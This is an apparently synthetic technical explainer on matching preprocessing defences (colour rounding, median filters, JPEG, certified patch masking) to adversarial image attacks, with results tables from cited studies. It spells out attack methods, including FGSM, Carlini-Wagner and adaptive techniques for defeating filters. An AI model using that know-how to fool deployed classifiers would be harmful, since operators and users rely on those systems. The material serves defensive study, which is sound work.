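# Choosing an input-preprocessing defence for a given adversarial attack

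## The attacks, the transformations and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen by an attacker, that makes a machine-learning model give a wrong output or one the attacker wants. In images the change is often too faint for a person to notice. A preprocessing defence is meant to destroy the perturbation by transforming every input before it reaches the model, for example by blurring an image, rounding its colours or compressing the file. Such defences are practical because the operator doesn't have to change or retrain the model, and most of the transformations take a few lines of code.

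Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*. Their network recognised a photograph from a German traffic-sign collection as a stop sign. After they added an adversarial perturbation, the network labelled the photograph a speed limit of 100, although a person would still have seen a stop sign. They then compressed the perturbed photograph with JPEG, a lossy format, and the network recognised it as a stop sign again.

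One repaired picture doesn't show whether JPEG was the best choice or whether it would have repaired a different attack. Some attacks change every pixel a little and others change a few pixels a lot, while some transformations erase faint detail and others erase outliers. An operator who expects a particular attack might therefore hope to choose a transformation to match it. Whether that works depends on how the attack builds its perturbation, what the transformation does to pixel values, and whether the attacker knows that the transformation is there.

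### Norm budgets

To a model, a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers: a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. A perturbation δ adds some amount, possibly zero, to each number. Researchers limit the attacker with a norm budget, and most use one of these:

- L-infinity, the largest single change: max |δᵢ|
- L2, the Euclidean length of the whole change: √(Σ δᵢ²)
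- L0, the number of pixels that change at all, by whatever amount

Image files normally store 256 levels per colour, numbered 0 to 255, so papers write L-infinity budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets every value change by up to eight levels. For L0, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) counts a colour pixel once if any of its three values differs. Other work counts each colour separately, so changing all three values of one pixel can have an L0 size of one or three.

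The same faint shift uses more of an L2 budget in a larger image, because moving all n values by exactly ε gives an L2 length of ε√n. None of the three budgets tracks what people see very closely. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call the norm-bounded attacker a highly limited model of real threats. They defend its use because it is well defined, and because a system that fails under small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail under realistic ones too.

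### The attack families

An attack is untargeted if any wrong answer counts as success and targeted if the attacker wants a specific one. Most of the attack families below exist in both forms.

The one-step gradient attack is the simplest. A model's loss J is a number that measures how wrong its output is, and anyone who holds the weights can compute how J responds to each input value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every value by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises the loss for the correct label y:

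x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

In their best-known picture, ε was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can represent. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists, reprints the figure, in which the network classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3%.

Goodfellow and his co-authors use a linear model to explain why such a small change can have a large effect. The model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, every product rises and the sum increases by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Moving each by 1/255 of its range shifts the sum about 590 times as far as moving one input of average weight across its whole range.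 Random noise of the same size raises some products and lowers others. If the weights are similar in size, the noise typically shifts the sum by only εm√n, which is smaller by a factor of about 388 for this image. Experiments show a difference in the same direction. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) notes that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

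Iterative gradient attacks take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each. The basic iterative method (BIM, also called I-FGSM) repeats

x′ₘ₊₁ = Clip(x′ₘ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(x′ₘ, y)))

with a step α smaller than ε, where Clip pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does the same from a random starting point inside the budget. Carlini and colleagues regard the two as nearly identical, so a comparison that lists both has tested little more than one attack. They also warn against relying on FGSM alone. Its inventors never meant it as a strong attack, and many weak defences stop it almost completely.

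Minimal-distortion attacks reverse the problem. Instead of doing the most damage within a budget, they look for the shortest perturbation that does any damage. DeepFool, an untargeted L2 attack, pretends that flat planes separate the model's classes, computes the shortest step across the nearest plane, takes it, and repeats with a fresh approximation until the label changes. The Carlini-Wagner attack solves an optimisation problem:

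minimise ‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), with x + δ still a valid image

Here f compares the model's raw class scores Z. It equals the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the target class t, but never falls below −κ. A search over the constant c finds the smallest value that still produces a success. The choice of κ matters a good deal for preprocessing. At κ = 0, the setting Carlini and Wagner used in their main experiments, the optimiser has no reason to go beyond the decision boundary, so a small disturbance may carry the image back. With a larger κ, the attacker accepts a larger perturbation in exchange for a margin of safety. Carlini and Wagner saw this fragility when they rounded the optimiser's continuous values to the integers that image files hold, which slightly degraded the attack. They could restore its quality with a search that altered one pixel value at a time.

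Sparse attacks limit how many pixels they change (the L0 norm) but can change each one by a large amount. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) uses gradients to estimate how changing each pair of pixels would affect the target class and all the other classes combined. It picks the pair that most raises the target while lowering the rest, changes both pixels, and repeats until the label flips or the attack reaches its pixel limit. The L0 version of Carlini-Wagner starts with every pixel free to change. It repeatedly runs the L2 attack and freezes the pixels that contributed least, stopping when the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels.

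Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, used all three norms to measure the perturbations these methods produce. The figures below come from 100 correctly classified images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For the targeted attacks (Carlini-Wagner and JSMA), the target was the next class in the list.

| Attack | Largest change (L-infinity) | Length (L2) | Pixels changed | Success |
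|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.016 | 0.863 | 99.7% | 85% |
| BIM | 0.008 | 0.368 | 99.3% | 92% |
| Carlini-Wagner L-infinity | 0.012 | 0.446 | 99.0% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 0.028 | 0.235 | 99.5% | 98% |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.034 | 0.288 | 76.8% | 100% |
| Carlini-Wagner L0 | 0.650 | 2.103 | 1.9% | 100% |
| JSMA | 0.896 | 4.954 | 7.9% | 100% |

A defender who knows only that a perturbation is "small" knows very little about its shape. BIM changes each value by at most about two levels out of 255, yet its perturbation has a larger L2 norm than DeepFool's, which changes some values by about seven levels. The L0 version of Carlini-Wagner changes only roughly 19 of the 1,024 pixels, but it changes some of them by most of their range.

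In a patch attack, the attacker makes visible changes to one connected region, or to an object in the scene, and may put anything there. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes two early cases in its taxonomy of attacks: printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer evade or deceive a face-recognition system, and black and white stickers that made a classifier misread road signs. Attackers who work in the physical world have to build perturbations that survive changes of distance, angle and lighting, which in effect already trains the perturbations against preprocessing. A patch can change about as many pixels as a sparse attack, but its pixels are side by side, which determines whether a local filter can remove them.

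In a query attack, the attacker doesn't need the model's weights, but sends it inputs and uses the outputs to search for an adversarial example. In a score-based attack, the attacker sees the model's confidence scores and can estimate a gradient from pairs of nearby queries. If L is the loss computed from those scores, x the input, u a direction and h a small step, then (L(x + hu) − L(x − hu)) / 2h approximates the slope of L along u. In a decision-based attack, the attacker sees only the final label. The Boundary Attack, the first of this type, moves along the boundary between inputs the model labels correctly and inputs it labels incorrectly. According to NIST, recent query attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

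A preprocessing defence affects a query attack earlier than it affects the others, because every answer the attacker receives during the search is computed on a transformed input. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) writes the loss that the attacker observes as L_real(D(x)), the true loss at the transformed input D(x). A random transformation can therefore disturb the search as well as the finished perturbation.

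Transfer attacks don't even query the victim model. The attacker computes a perturbation on a surrogate model and uses it against the victim, which is a different model. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested such attacks on 1,000 images with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. BIM succeeded on 99.6% of the images against its own surrogate, ResNet-50, but on only 36.5% against another convolutional network, VGG-16, and 7.5% against a vision transformer. FGSM succeeded on only 49.2% against the surrogate but did better than BIM against both victims, with 54.6% on VGG-16 and 11.9% on the vision transformer. BIM's extra steps seem to fit the perturbation to details of the surrogate. A transformation in front of the model also changes such details, so some of the attacks that are strongest in white-box tests may be the easiest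 to disrupt.

### The transformations

Bit-depth reduction leaves fewer colour levels. To keep i bits, Xu and colleagues multiply each value by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest integer and divide by 2ⁱ − 1. Keeping 4 bits leaves 16 levels, which on the file scale are 0, 17, 34 and so on up to 255.

Suppose the attacker raises a pixel by 8. If the pixel starts at 136, which is exactly a level, it moves to 144 and rounds back to 136, which removes the perturbation. If it starts at 144, it would round down to 136 without the attack, but the attack moves it to 152, which rounds up to 153. The model's input then changes by 17, and raising the pixel by only 1 would have had the same effect.

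The seventeen file values from 128 to 144 all round to 136. An upward shift of 8 leaves nine of them at that level and moves the other eight to the next level, 17 higher. If pixel values are evenly spread, the average shift after rounding is therefore 8/17 of 17, which is 8. Rounding leaves the average shift unchanged but concentrates it in fewer pixels. Against a linear model the attack would on average be as strong as before, so any benefit on photographs must come from how a real network responds to the scrambled pattern. How well rounding works depends on the images as much as on the attack. In MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits, nearly all pixels are close to black or white. With 1-bit rounding at a threshold of one half, a pixel at 0 or 1 keeps its value until the attacker moves it by half the scale.

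A median filter replaces each pixel with the median of the values in a window around it. Suppose the attacker has altered at most four of the nine values in a 3 by 3 window. The median is the fifth smallest value, so at most four values lie below it and at most four lie above it. At least five values are unaltered, so they cannot all lie below the median or all lie above it. The output therefore stays within the range of the unaltered values, however extreme the altered ones are.

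A median filter's output can change even when an attacker alters fewer than half the pixels in its window. If the window holds 100, 102, 103, 105, 106, 108, 110, 111 and 113, the median is 106. Setting the four lowest values to 255 changes each by at least 150 but raises the median by only 7, to 113. Setting a fifth value to 255 makes the median 255. The filter therefore copes better with scattered altered pixels than with a solid patch, which can cover most of a window. It also doesn't remove a faint shift of the whole window, because if every value rises by 8, so does the median.

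Xu and colleagues also use a 2-by-2 window and take the larger of the two middle values, so two brightened pixels out of four are enough to control the output, but two darkened ones are not. A Gaussian blur has no such threshold. It takes a weighted average of the neighbours, so part of every outlier spreads into the pixels around it.

Non-local means also averages, but over similar patches rather than nearby pixels. For each small patch, the filter searches a larger area for similar ones and gives the most similar patches the most weight. A common weight for patches P and Q is exp(−‖P − Q‖² / h²), where h sets the filter's strength. If the disturbance has a mean of zero and differs from patch to patch, averaging cancels it and keeps the edges of objects. An adversarial perturbation is not designed to meet either condition. In the notation of Xu and colleagues, a filter labelled 11-3-4 searches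 an area of 11 by 11 pixels for patches of 3 by 3, with strength 4.

Gaussian noise replaces x with x + σz, where the entries of z are drawn afresh each time from the standard normal distribution and σ sets the strength. In the linear model this does nothing against the attacker's shift, because the noise adds zero to the sum on average. Goodfellow and colleagues made that point about noise added during training, which barely helped. Two versions of a digit classifier trained on noisy inputs still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images. Noise at inference time has to work in other ways, such as moving an image back across a boundary it has only just crossed, or disrupting an attack that searches by querying the model. Much stronger noise needs a second stage to be usable, either a majority vote over many noisy copies (randomized smoothing) or a generative model that removes the noise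 (diffusion purification).

JPEG compression works on frequencies. The encoder first separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at lower resolution. It then cuts the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a sum of patterns, which range from flat to finely striped. Finally, it rounds the coefficient C of each pattern to a multiple of a step q, giving q · round(C/q). The steps are larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice, and a lower quality setting enlarges them all. This is bit-depth reduction applied to patterns instead of pixels, so the same caution about thresholds applies. Rounding removes a small change to a coefficient unless the change crosses a rounding threshold, in which case it grows to a full step q.

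Das and colleagues found that DeepFool's success on CIFAR-10 fell most steeply at JPEG quality 100, where the rounding is slightest. They suggest that DeepFool puts much of its perturbation into colour, which their encoder stores at lower resolution at any quality setting. If they are right, a transformation can counter an attack through a step that nobody chose for that purpose. JPEG did less against larger perturbations. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier test in which compression at quality 10 out of 100 undid at most 30% of successful FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255.

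Random resizing and padding scales the image to a random size and places it at a random position in a larger blank frame. For example, a 310 × 310 image in a 331 × 331 frame has 22 × 22 = 484 possible positions. Interpolation mixes neighbouring pixel values, and the offset shifts the image relative to the network's internal grid, so a perturbation tuned to exact pixel positions no longer lines up. The image still shows the same object, only at a slightly different size and position.

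### What the attacker knows

The usual terms describe what an attacker knows about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, a black-box attacker can at most query it, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) separately grades the attacker's knowledge of the defence as zero, limited or perfect, for systems that try to detect attacks. The same grades suit preprocessing defences.

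An unaware attacker may know every weight of the model but computes the perturbation as if there were no preprocessing. Xu and colleagues measured how well their filters repair images against this kind of attacker, whom they describe as powerful and as using white-box techniques. NIST, by contrast, defines white-box attacks broadly enough to include attackers who also know the defence. The term "white-box" in a paper on preprocessing is therefore ambiguous unless the paper specifies what the attacker knew about the transformation.

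A partly aware attacker expects some processing but has to guess which. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) considers an attacker who does not know how the victim's system crops and resizes a face. It proposes averaging the attack's loss over N candidate procedures, each with a randomly chosen face detector or a random resize and interpolation method, and optimising one perturbation against the average. The attacker needs a reasonable list of possible pipelines but does not need to know which one the system uses.

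An adaptive attacker knows the defence and designs the perturbation to survive it. Sometimes knowing the rounding rule is enough. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker facing a 1-bit colour filter can submit an image whose values are all 0.49 or 0.51. The image looks uniformly grey to a person, but the filter turns it into whatever black and white picture the attacker chose. For other defences, the attacker can adapt gradient attacks by using a smooth approximation of steps that have no usable gradient (BPDA) or by averaging gradients over many draws of a random defence (EOT).

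*GateDrain* (2026) studied a system that runs a small model on a local device and sends an input to the cloud when the small model's prediction is uncertain. The attacker perturbs inputs so that the device sends them to the cloud needlessly. Preprocessing seemed to protect the device when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker optimised through it, all twelve settings again sent at least 99.8% of attacked inputs to the cloud, and six sent all of them.

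Carlini and colleagues conclude that there is no justification for studying the unaware attacker as a threat in its own right, and call a defence's success against one "an absolute bare-minimum". They base this on Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, that a designer should assume the method is public and keep only a key secret. The secret should be easy to replace and impossible to work out from queries. Fresh noise with a known distribution meets these requirements, but a single fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by subtraction.

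*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) lets a defender hide slightly more, including possibly the weights and the values of random draws. It also states that slowing an attack from one second to ten does not increase robustness. These standards are strict, and an operator worried only about ready-made adversarial images might reasonably care about the case where the attacker is unaware of the defence. Evidence from that case applies only to that case. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) applies the same limit when it classifies studies, so testing a fixed perturbation against a fixed defence cannot support a claim about an attacker who knows the defence.

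### The measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked inputs that the model gets right, and a transformation's clean accuracy drop is the number of percentage points by which it lowers that accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that achieve the attacker's goal. Robust accuracy and attack success rate add up to 100% over the same images for an untargeted attack, but may not for a targeted one, because the model can give a wrong answer other than the one the attacker chose.

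*MissClick* (2026) tests JPEG compression and Gaussian blur on models that read a screenshot and return the point where a software agent should click. JPEG at quality 75 lowered the clean accuracy of one model, OS-Atlas, from 84.20% to 79.25%, and that of another, UGround, from 88.29% to 87.50%. A light Gaussian blur lowered it by 3.4 and 0.6 points, respectively. The loss in clean accuracy thus depends on the model as well as the transformation. Either transformation reduced targeted attack success to below 5% on both models when the attacker was unaware of the processing, but this figure does not show how often the agent still clicked in the right place.

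The older experiments need careful interpretation because of how they count successful attacks and how few images they use. Das and colleagues count an attack as successful if it changes the label of an image that the model previously classified correctly. This rate fell and then rose again as they increased JPEG compression, and they think damage from the compression itself may be part of the reason. If so, some errors caused by the defence were counted as successful attacks. With 100 images, as in the CIFAR-10 table above, each image accounts for one percentage point, and a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of five points. A gap of two or three points between filters is therefore too small to rank them.

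A rule that matches transformations to attacks has to specify the attack, its budget and how much the attacker knows. Such a rule states that, under those conditions, one transformation leaves higher robust accuracy than the alternatives for a similar loss of clean accuracy. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that success rates are not directly comparable across different assumptions about the attacker's abilities and goals. Comparing JPEG's score in one paper with the median filter's score in another therefore cannot establish such a rule; the transformations have to be tested against the same attack on the same model.

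## Sparse, spread-out and localised perturbations

The best-known rule for matching a filter to an attack is based on where the perturbation lies. Xu and colleagues state in their conference slides that bit-depth reduction, which rounds colours, works better against L-infinity and L2 attacks, which change many pixels slightly. They recommend median smoothing for L0 attacks, which change a few pixels a lot. The slides give this advice below results for handwritten digits. The group's results for photographs support the advice on median smoothing but not the advice on bit-depth reduction.

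### Eleven attacks and six filters

The rule comes from an experiment in which Xu and colleagues used the first 100 correctly classified test images from each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran eleven attacks: FGSM, BIM, DeepFool, and two runs each of JSMA and the three versions of Carlini-Wagner. In each pair, one run aimed for the next class in the list and the other for the class to which the model gave the lowest probability. The attacker did not know about the filters.

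The table shows the percentage of attacked images that the model classified correctly after each filter. Targeted attacks used the next class as the target, and CW stands for Carlini-Wagner. The last column shows accuracy on unattacked images. The DeepFool cells for MNIST are empty because people could not recognise the attacked images, and the JSMA cells for ImageNet are empty because the attack ran out of memory.

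| Images | Filter | FGSM | BIM | CW L-infinity | DeepFool | CW L2 | CW L0 | JSMA | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 54 | 9 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 27 | 99.4 |
| | 1-bit colour | 92 | 87 | 100 | – | 83 | 0 | 50 | 99.3 |
| | 2×2 median | 61 | 16 | 70 | – | 51 | 39 | 62 | 99.3 |
| | 3×3 median | 59 | 14 | 43 | – | 51 | 67 | 82 | 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 15 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 94.8 |
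| | 5-bit colour | 17 | 13 | 12 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 21 | 94.6 |
| | 4-bit colour | 21 | 29 | 69 | 72 | 84 | 7 | 23 | 93.1 |
| | 2×2 median | 38 | 56 | 84 | 83 | 87 | 88 | 84 | 89.3 |
| | non-local means | 27 | 46 | 80 | 76 | 84 | 11 | 44 | 91.2 |
| ImageNet | none | 1 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 10 | 0 | – | 69.7 |
| | 5-bit colour | 2 | 0 | 33 | 21 | 68 | 7 | – | 69.4 |
| | 4-bit colour | 5 | 4 | 66 | 44 | 84 | 38 | – | 68.0 |
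| | 2×2 median | 22 | 28 | 75 | 72 | 81 | 85 | – | 65.4 |
| | 3×3 median | 33 | 41 | 73 | 66 | 77 | 81 | – | 62.1 |
| | non-local means | 10 | 25 | 77 | 57 | 87 | 43 | – | 65.4 |

The filters differ most against the L0 version of Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, the 2-by-2 median filter raised accuracy against this attack from 0% to 88%, while 4-bit colour reached 7% and non-local means 11%. On MNIST, 1-bit colour restored every image altered by the L-infinity version but none altered by the L0 version.

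On MNIST, 1-bit rounding fails only where the attack moves a pixel across the middle of the scale, so its success depends on the largest changes. Measurements by Xu and colleagues fit this closely. The largest change averaged 0.25 for the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner, and rounding restored 100% of its images. For FGSM and BIM it averaged 0.30, and accuracy was 92% and 87%. For the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner it averaged 0.66, and accuracy was 83%. When the L2 attack aimed for the least likely class, the average was 0.73 and accuracy was 66%. The L0 version changed pixels by almost the full scale, and a black pixel turned white stays white after rounding.

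JSMA also makes full-scale changes, yet 1-bit colour raised accuracy against it from 27% to 50%. The model misclassified successful JSMA images with only about 75% confidence, compared with more than 99% for Carlini-Wagner, so rounding the grey edges of the strokes may have been enough to restore the correct label for some of them.

On CIFAR-10, the L-infinity version of the attack changed no value by more than about 3 of the 255 levels. 4-bit colour has levels 17 apart, so if pixel values are evenly spread, at most 18% of them cross a rounding threshold. The network classified 69% of the images correctly despite the changes that remained. With 5-bit colour, the levels are about 8 apart, up to 37% of values can cross, and accuracy was only 12%. The L0 version changed some values by about 166 levels. Rounding to 4 bits moves a value by at most 8.5 levels, so it removes little of such a large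 change.

The median filter works on those pixels because they are rare. If the roughly 19 altered pixels in a CIFAR-10 image were scattered at random, only about two of the 2-by-2 windows would contain more than one. On MNIST the attacker altered 4.7% of the pixels, and the 2-by-2 median reached only 39%. The 3-by-3 median reached 67%, probably because an attacker must alter five pixels to control a 3-by-3 window, compared with two for a 2-by-2 window.

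Non-local means fails on sparse perturbations because a patch containing one severely altered pixel looks like no other patch in the image. The filter has no similar patches to average it with, so it returns the patch nearly unchanged.

The evidence for medians against sparse perturbations therefore covers all three collections, if the window is large enough. The evidence for rounding against faint perturbations comes from MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the median scores highest in every column, including the L-infinity and L2 columns where the rule recommends rounding. On ImageNet the median trails the best filter by two points against the L-infinity version of Carlini-Wagner and by six against the L2 version, but 100 images are too few to conclude much from either gap. Rounding's advantage on photographs is that it reduces clean accuracy less. On CIFAR-10, 4-bit colour lowers clean accuracy by 1.7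 points and the median lowers it by 5.6, while against the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner they restore accuracy to 84% and 87%. Whether the median's extra three points under attack justify losing four more on ordinary images depends on how often attacks occur. That calculation is left for a later section, as is the question of why FGSM and BIM still succeed against filters that stop Carlini-Wagner.

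On ImageNet, 4-bit colour raised accuracy against the L0 version to 38%, and to 67% when the attacker aimed for the least likely class. Rounding can't have removed the attacker's changes, which spanned 90% of the scale, but it did alter the other 99.7% of the pixels. The model had also been less confident about the least-likely-class images. The most likely explanation is that rounding pushed images back across a boundary they had only just crossed, restoring the correct label without removing the perturbation.

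### Patches

The argument for medians doesn't apply to patches, because a patch can fill the filter's whole window. In *Local Gradients Smoothing*, Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018) tested filters against patches, using the classifier Inception v3 and the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used LaVAN, an attack that fills a small square with unrestricted noise. They placed the squares near the image border, away from the main object, and computed the noise without accounting for any filter. They also made 1,000 images with a printable patch that covered 10% of the picture and caused the model to classify it as "toaster" with at least 90% confidence.

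| Filter | Clean | 2% patch | 3% patch | 4% patch | 10% printable patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.6 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| local gradients smoothing | 71.1 | 70.9 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 90.5 |
| digital watermarking | 52.8 | 67.7 | 66.2 | 64.6 | 80 |
| 3×3 median | 70.6 | 63.9 | 62.2 | 59.8 | 49.1 |
| JPEG, quality 30 | 70.0 | 45.0 | 33.7 | 22.0 | 45 |
| total variance minimisation | 70.2 | 14.5 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 1 |
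| 3-bit colour | 72.8 | 13.4 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 0 |

The figures are percentages of images classified correctly. The last column uses a selected set of images, so its figures can be compared between filters but not with the other columns. All the filters except digital watermarking have similar clean accuracy, because Naseer and colleagues chose the settings to make it similar.

Colour rounding does almost nothing, because at 3 bits it moves a value by at most 18 levels out of 255, far too little to erase noise that runs from black to white. JPEG is limited in a similar way. It changes each frequency coefficient by at most half a rounding step, and a high-contrast patch produces coefficients many times larger than a step. Stronger compression enlarges the steps, but at quality 10 the model still got only 53.1% right with the smallest patch, and clean accuracy dropped by 15 points. Total variance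 minimisation, which rebuilds the image to minimise differences between neighbouring pixels, removes small variations but leaves large, concentrated ones.

The median filter did much better than expected from the argument about solid patches. It couldn't remove the patch, but it could change the pattern inside it, and LaVAN noise, according to Naseer and colleagues, stops working if it moves by even a few pixels. The printable patch is sturdier, because its makers optimised it over many positions and transformations, and the median filter fell below 50% against it. The printable patch is also much larger, so the experiment doesn't separate the effects of size and sturdiness.

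Local gradients smoothing looks for the patch before acting on it. At each pixel it measures how sharply the image changes,

‖∇x‖ = √((∂x/∂a)² + (∂x/∂b)²),

where a and b are the horizontal and vertical directions, and rescales the result to a map g that runs from 0 to 1 across the image. It divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, keeps the blocks whose average exceeds 0.1 and sets g to zero everywhere else. Then it replaces each pixel x by x · (1 − λg), with λg capped at 1. At λ = 2.3, a pixel in one of the chosen blocks goes to zero once its g reaches 0.43. The filter thus blots out most of a noisy patch and touches little else. It costs 4.6 points of clean accuracy, mostly from finely textured regions that it mistakes for noise, and after that a 2% patch costs next to nothing. The border placement helped, since blotting out a patch there hides no part of the object.

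Digital watermarking finds the region that most influences the model's prediction and repairs it. In a patched image that region is usually the patch, but in a clean image it is the object, so the defence scored lower on clean images than on attacked ones.

### Masks that come with a proof

Both of those defences have to recognise the patch, and an attacker can try to make it unrecognisable. Masking defences aim for a guarantee that holds whatever the patch contains. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) explains why small patches do so much damage. In ResNet-50, a standard classifier, each feature in the last convolutional layer depends on a region of 483 by 483 pixels, which is larger than the usual input image. A patch covering 3% of an ImageNet picture therefore reaches most of the features. In the paper's test, the patch raised the share of features that pointed to a wrong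 class from 59.9% to 84.4%, and the model misclassified 99.9% of the images.

PatchGuard uses a network in which each feature depends on a small region of the image, so a patch corrupts only a few features. It then discards features that give suspiciously strong evidence for one class. Large corrupted values are therefore discarded, and small ones can't outweigh the remaining features, which makes it possible to prove robustness to patches. Because PatchGuard requires a special model, it is not strictly a preprocessing defence. Such models reached only about 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet when ordinary classifiers reached 80% or more.

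Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, moved the masks from the features to the image, so the operator can use any classifier. Wherever the patch lies, at least one mask must cover it completely. *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor, states that if the patch is p pixels wide and the masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a 5-pixel patch in a 32-pixel image, a grid of 36 masks, each 9 pixels wide and starting 5 pixels apart, is enough. Starting the masks closer together allows each one to be smaller and hide less of the object, but the model has to run more times.

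The defence runs the model once with each mask. If all the labels agree, it returns that label. Otherwise, it takes each mask that gave a minority label, adds every other mask in turn, and returns the minority label if all the two-mask labels agree with it. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label.

The proof assumes that the model labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. Suppose an attacker adds a patch. Some mask m covers the patch completely, so the image under m is the same as the clean image under m. The model therefore gives the correct label under m, and still does when a second mask is added. If any other mask leads to a wrong label, adding m removes the patch and changes the answer to the correct label, so the wrong label fails the test. If the correct label is in the minority, it passes the test,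 and if it is in the majority, no wrong label passes. The defence returns the correct label in both cases, even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

On ImageNet, with a square patch covering 2% of the pixels at any position, PatchCleanser had 83.9% clean accuracy and certified 62.1% of the test images. The 62.1% is a lower bound on accuracy against every possible patch of that size, whereas each figure for a filter describes one attack. But the bound applies to a labelled test set, and Xiang and his co-authors say they do not aim to guarantee the answer for an individual image in the wild without a known label.

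An operator who doesn't know an incoming image's true label could try to certify it by checking whether the model gives the same answer with and without every pair of masks. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MRCert* that this check can never certify an image whose patch has fooled the model, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct answer, which differs from the unmasked one. MRCert applies up to four masks at a time to tell clean, patched and doubly patched images apart. Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Among the images that fooled the base model, MRCert gave a correct and certified label for 35.1%, and PatchCURE for none. Over the whole attacked set, PatchCURE was right on 67.6% of images and MRCert on 62.4%, but PatchCURE gave the operator no way to know which answers to trust.

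*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher certified accuracy than PatchCleanser, 75.5% against 62.1% for the same patch size and type of classifier, using a single round of masks. The masks cover every possible patch position k times, and if exactly k masked images agree on a class that differs from the rest, the defence returns that class. The paper's theorems concern the coverage, and the voting rule seems to leave a gap. Suppose k is 6, and the six images with the patch covered vote for the correct class, along with one other image. If exactly six of the remaining images vote for the same wrong class, that class satisfies the rule, while the correct class, with seven votes, does not. Perhaps no real patch could cause this, but a guarantee has to rule it out, so the 75.5% is best treated as provisional.

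A masking defence can have a sound proof and still certify few images if the masks hide what the model needs. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applied PatchCleanser to German traffic signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the image. The defence certified only 1.7% of the images with a small network and 4.8% with ResNet-50. Speed-limit signs differ from one another only in the digits at the centre, and one mask can cover them. With the small network, masks near the border caused error rates of about 3%, while the four central masks caused rates of 50% to 59%. Against actual patches, the defence slightly lowered ResNet-50's accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6%.

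Saxena and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on images covered by pairs of the defence's own masks. Certified accuracy rose to 53.5% and 60.0%, and ResNet-50 classified 85.7% of patched images correctly. Retraining gives up the main convenience of preprocessing. *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) had already used retraining to improve masking on everyday photographs, but on traffic signs it appears to be necessary.

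### When the shape is uncertain or the attacker expects the filter

An operator who follows the matching rule assumes that they know the perturbation's shape, that the attacker won't change it, and that the attacker doesn't expect the filter.

The same attack can produce different kinds of perturbation on different datasets. Eleftheriadis, Symeonidis and Katsaros (2024), in *Adversarial robustness improvement for deep neural networks*, measured the L2 version of Carlini-Wagner. On MNIST it resembled a sparse attack, typically changing 24% of the pixels, some by 99% of the scale, whereas on CIFAR-10 it resembled a faint one, changing every pixel by no more than about 1.5%. Xu and colleagues describe choosing one filter for one known attack as "unrealistically optimistic", so they combined several filters in a detector, which a later section covers.

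An attacker is also not limited to one shape of perturbation. Masking defences show this most clearly, because their proofs hold even if the attacker knows about the defence, but depend heavily on the size and number of the patches. Zhou and colleagues report that neither PatchCURE nor a competing defence could certify any 224 by 224 pixel image against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger. *STROKE* (2026) tests sparse structural occlusions, whose shape is between scattered pixels and a solid square. PatchGuard lowered the attack's success rate and made it use many more queries, but some occlusions still changed the model's answer.

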